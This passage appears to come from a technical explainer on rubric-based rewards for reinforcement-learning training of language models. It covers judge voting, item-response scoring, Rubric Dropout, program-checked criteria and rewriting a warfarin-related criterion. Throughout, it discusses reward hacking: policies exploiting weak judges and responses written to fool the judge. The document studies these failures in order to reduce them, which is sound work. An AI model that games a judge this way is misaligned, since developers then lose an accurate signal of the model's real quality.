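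In the earlier example of a 4-point criterion requiring a dose and a warning, the judge credited 70 percent of responses that gave only the dose. Adding the warning therefore raised the score by 1.2 points on average. If each dose-only response has a 70 percent chance of getting credit each time it is judged, taking the majority of five votes would reduce that gain to about 0.65 points and weaken the incentive to add the warning. If the judge instead always credits the same 70 percent of responses, the average gain stays at 1.2 points with voting.

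Two studies of rubric judges suggest that voting sometimes has little random noise to remove. GPT-5.5 rarely changed its verdict when Yazdani and colleagues repeated a question. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues compared a training judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger reference judge late in training. On medical responses from the largest policy, GPT-4o-mini accepted 41.5 percent of all criteria when the reference judge rejected them, and the reverse happened on only 2.5 percent. The reference judge accepted about half the criteria on these responses, so random errors would have been less one-sided.

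Voting helps more when a judge is inconsistent. Roy and colleagues use a majority of five because about 60 percent of one rubric's wrong preference judgments came out right when they asked again. That figure can overstate the benefit, because they repeated only the wrong judgments, and some of the correct ones would presumably have come out wrong if repeated.

### Estimating quality from the pattern of verdicts

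Yazdani and colleagues change how the score is calculated after the judge has finished. Their method, Rubric Response Theory, is based on item response theory, which test designers use to estimate a student's ability from which questions the student answered correctly. Rubric Response Theory treats each criterion as a test question and each response as a student.

Every criterion has two properties. Its difficulty, d, is the quality at which a response has an even chance of passing. Its discrimination, g, is how sharply the chance of passing rises with quality. For a response of quality q, the chance of a pass on criterion j is

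$$P_j(q) = \Phi\big(g_j\,(q - d_j)\big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. A network predicts d and g from the prompt and the text of the criterion. Software then finds the quality that best explains the verdicts:

$$\hat{q} = \arg\max_q \left[\sum_j \log P(\text{verdict}_j \mid q) - \frac{q^2}{2\sigma^2}\right]$$

The last term pulls the estimate toward an average of zero, and σ sets how far quality typically varies. GRPO uses the estimate, q̂, as the reward. After each training step, the network adjusts its values of d and g to better predict the latest verdicts.

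In this invented example, criteria A and B are worth equal points and have average difficulty (d = 0), but A has a discrimination of 2 and B has a discrimination of 0.5. σ is 1.

| The response passes | Points reward | Estimated quality |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.00 | +0.66 |
| only A | 0.50 | +0.36 |
| only B | 0.50 | −0.36 |
| neither | 0.00 | −0.66 |

Passing A now counts more than three times as much as passing B. Differences in difficulty can also separate responses that pass the same number of criteria. With all discriminations set equal, the estimates separated 83.3 percent of such pairs in the medical data and 39.3 percent in the science data.

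This method handles some judge errors well. If the judge passes nearly everything on one criterion, the network learns that the criterion is easy, so a pass counts for little. It also assigns low discrimination to a criterion with erratic verdicts. But if the rubric's author wanted B for its own sake, perhaps as a safety warning, reducing its influence is the wrong correction. Judge errors already reduce the incentive to meet a badly worded criterion, and this method would reduce it further.

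The method also has no outside standard of quality. If a judge favors long responses on every criterion, the verdicts for those responses rise together, just as they would if the responses were better. This may be why the method did worse than plain points when Yazdani and colleagues added errors linked to length. Wording could also affect the reward in a new way if the network predicts different difficulties for two equivalent wordings that the judge treats alike, but nobody has tested this.

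The training results were modest. With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy, the average share of criteria met across four datasets rose from 73.4 percent with ordinary GRPO to 75.1 percent with the method. With two other policies, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points. Each setting had one training run, and the measure was close to what training rewarded. On separate benchmarks, the gains were 0.1 to 0.7 points. However, responses were typically 11 to 48 percent shorter than those from ordinary GRPO.

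The method can also cut judging costs by judging only some of the criteria, starting with those expected to be most informative about the current responses. When it judged half the criteria, average scores stayed within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with all criteria judged, and each training step took 24 to 29 percent less time than when the same method judged them all.

### Changing the reward during training

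Rubric Dropout randomly removes some criteria from the reward at each step, without changing the judge or the wording. It aims to stop the policy from relying on a trick that satisfies the same criterion every time. Before GRPO rescales the rewards, dropout reduces every average advantage by the same proportion, so any benefit must come from the added variation.

Suppose two responses are each 4 points ahead of the group, one because of a single 4-point criterion and the other because of four 1-point criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being removed, both leads average 2 points, but the first is always 0 or 4 while the second is usually between 1 and 3. The training signal is therefore noisier when a response's lead comes from a single criterion.

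Yang and colleagues checked for reward hacking with two measures, both on test prompts from outside the training data. One is the gap between the training judge's score and the reference judge's score. The other is the overclaimed share, the percentage of criteria that the training judge credits but the reference judge rejects. GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, which supplied the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the reference judge. The table shows averages for Qwen3-8B between steps 400 and 600.

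| Training and test | Criteria dropped | Reference score | Gap between judges | Overclaimed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, HealthBench-Hard | none | 28.2 | 40.3 | 40.4% |
| | about 30% | 29.2 | 38.7 | 38.9% |
| | about 50% | 30.1 | 38.4 | 37.2% |
| Science, ResearchQA | none | 50.4 | 37.2 | 37.3% |
| | about 30% | 56.8 | 29.9 | 29.8% |
| | about 50% | 57.4 | 29.5 | 29.5% |

The science gains are large, but the medical ones may be due to chance. Every setting had a single run except Qwen3-4B on medical prompts with half the criteria dropped, which had two. Those runs averaged 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 for the run without dropout, so the reported gain of 3 points appears only in the first run.

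Dropout mainly slowed the decline after the policy reached its best score. Without dropout, the reference score peaked at 31.2 in medicine and 67.5 in science, higher than all the later averages in the table. A developer with a reference judge could stop training near the peak. Dropout is more useful when nobody can check the reference score often enough to find that peak, and it adds no judge calls.

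Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, and ordinary dropout may remove one copy while the other keeps rewarding the same behavior. When half the criteria are dropped independently, both copies are dropped only about a quarter of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar text and removes them together. It raised the reference score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points in the six comparisons reported, although ordinary dropout did better in the other pair of runs for Qwen3-4B in medicine.

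The same experiments are a reason to be cautious about reweighting criteria. POW3R, a method that gives more weight to criteria that separate the current responses, scored 1.2 points below the run without dropout. Yazdani and colleagues, however, found that POW3R beat ordinary GRPO by 0.9 points. The two studies used different versions of POW3R and different measures, but the judge may also matter. Yazdani and colleagues trained with GPT-5.5 as the judge, and a weaker judge may let the policy exploit the criteria that separate its responses. Item-response rewards could have the same problem, but nobody has trained a policy with them under a weak judge.

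*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces some of a judge's verdicts with a program's check, in a method for models that answer questions about images. If a criterion concerns a value such as a number, a time or a position, a language model extracts the value from the response and a program compares it with the target. A judge scores the other criteria, giving no, half or full credit. The program checked 61 percent of the criteria in the paper's data.

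The extractor isn't given the target, because it might copy the right answer instead of finding the one in the response. Neither model is given the image, because it could use the image to work out the answer itself. To test these precautions, Yu and colleagues made 250 bad responses of each of four kinds and measured how often those responses received undeserved credit.

| Bad response | Full method | Target visible | No program check |
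|---|---|---|---|
| No final answer | 11.5% | 15.7% | 15.1% |
| Irrelevant | 1.5% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 7.5% | 7.1% |
| Written to fool the judge | 18.0% | 22.4% | 21.2% |

All three versions were about 95 percent accurate on ordinary responses, so a normal accuracy test would not have shown the difference. Training the judge seems to have mattered more. It raised accuracy on these responses from 71.7 to 95.0 percent, partly because the untrained model often chose the wrong route or check.

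Rewards also depend on which criteria are essential. A response gets zero if it fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them, so extra details can't make up for a serious omission. But one false refusal can erase the whole reward. With three essential criteria and a 5 percent chance of false refusal on each, a perfect response would get zero about 14 percent of the time.

Yu and colleagues' full method raised average scores on 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points compared with rewarding only the final answer. Since the method also adds rubrics, the comparison doesn't show how much the program checks contributed. Those checks would help with a dose or a date, but they can't check whether an explanation is clear.

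### Rewriting one criterion

A rubric for the patient on warfarin might include a negated, compound and vague criterion that awards 6 points if the response "does not fail to give an appropriate acetaminophen dose and an adequate warning about warfarin".

The negation is the easiest part to fix. "Does not fail to give" means "gives", so the criterion can become "gives an appropriate acetaminophen dose and an adequate warning about warfarin" without changing the standard. Changing "does not give an inappropriate dose" to "gives an appropriate dose" would change the standard, because a response with no dose satisfies the first wording but not the second.

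A physician has to decide what "appropriate" and "adequate" mean in a criterion. Suppose the physician wants the response to limit acetaminophen to 2 grams a day (a figure chosen for illustration) and explain its interaction with warfarin. The criterion then reads: "Tells the patient to take no more than 2 grams of acetaminophen a day and says that regular use can strengthen warfarin's effect."

The judge should check these two requirements separately, but the author still has to decide how to award the points. The table is based on the assumption that, on the compound criterion, the judge credits 70 percent of responses that give only the dose and all complete responses. On the separate criteria, it is assumed to credit an unmet requirement 10 percent of the time and refuse credit for a met one 5 percent of the time, with independent errors.

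| Scoring | Only the dose | Dose and warning | Gain from adding the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One compound criterion, 6 points | 4.2 | 6.0 | 1.8 |
| Two criteria, 3 points each | 3.2 | 5.7 | 2.6 |
| Two verdicts, 6 points only if both are yes | 0.6 | 5.4 | 4.8 |

If the dose is dangerous without the warning, the last option best matches the physician's intention. It keeps the original "and" but has software enforce it. However, a group with no complete response gets almost no useful signal, so this option works only if the policy already produces both parts sometimes.

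For the dose, the judge can extract the response's daily limit for this patient without seeing the physician's figure. A program can then check that this limit is no more than 2 grams. If the response gives no limit, the verdict is no.

A judge must still decide whether a response gives the warning, so the author should test it with responses it might misgrade. One might say only "ask your pharmacist about interactions". If the judge gives it credit, the author can add to the criterion: "General advice to ask a professional about interactions does not count." The author should also try a good answer in unexpected words, such as "acetaminophen can make your blood thinner work too well". If the judge rejects it, the criterion should state that any wording with the same meaning counts.

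Finally, a physician can label a few dozen responses, including borderline ones, and the author can ask the judge both whether each response gives the warning and whether it omits it. The physician's labels are a better standard than the old verdicts because the rewrite deliberately changed what earns credit. If switching questions shifts the scores by about the same amount for every response, GRPO will mostly cancel the shift, and training doesn't need the second question. If the answers conflict mainly on borderline warnings, the physician should decide which of those warnings count and add an example of each kind to the judge's prompt.
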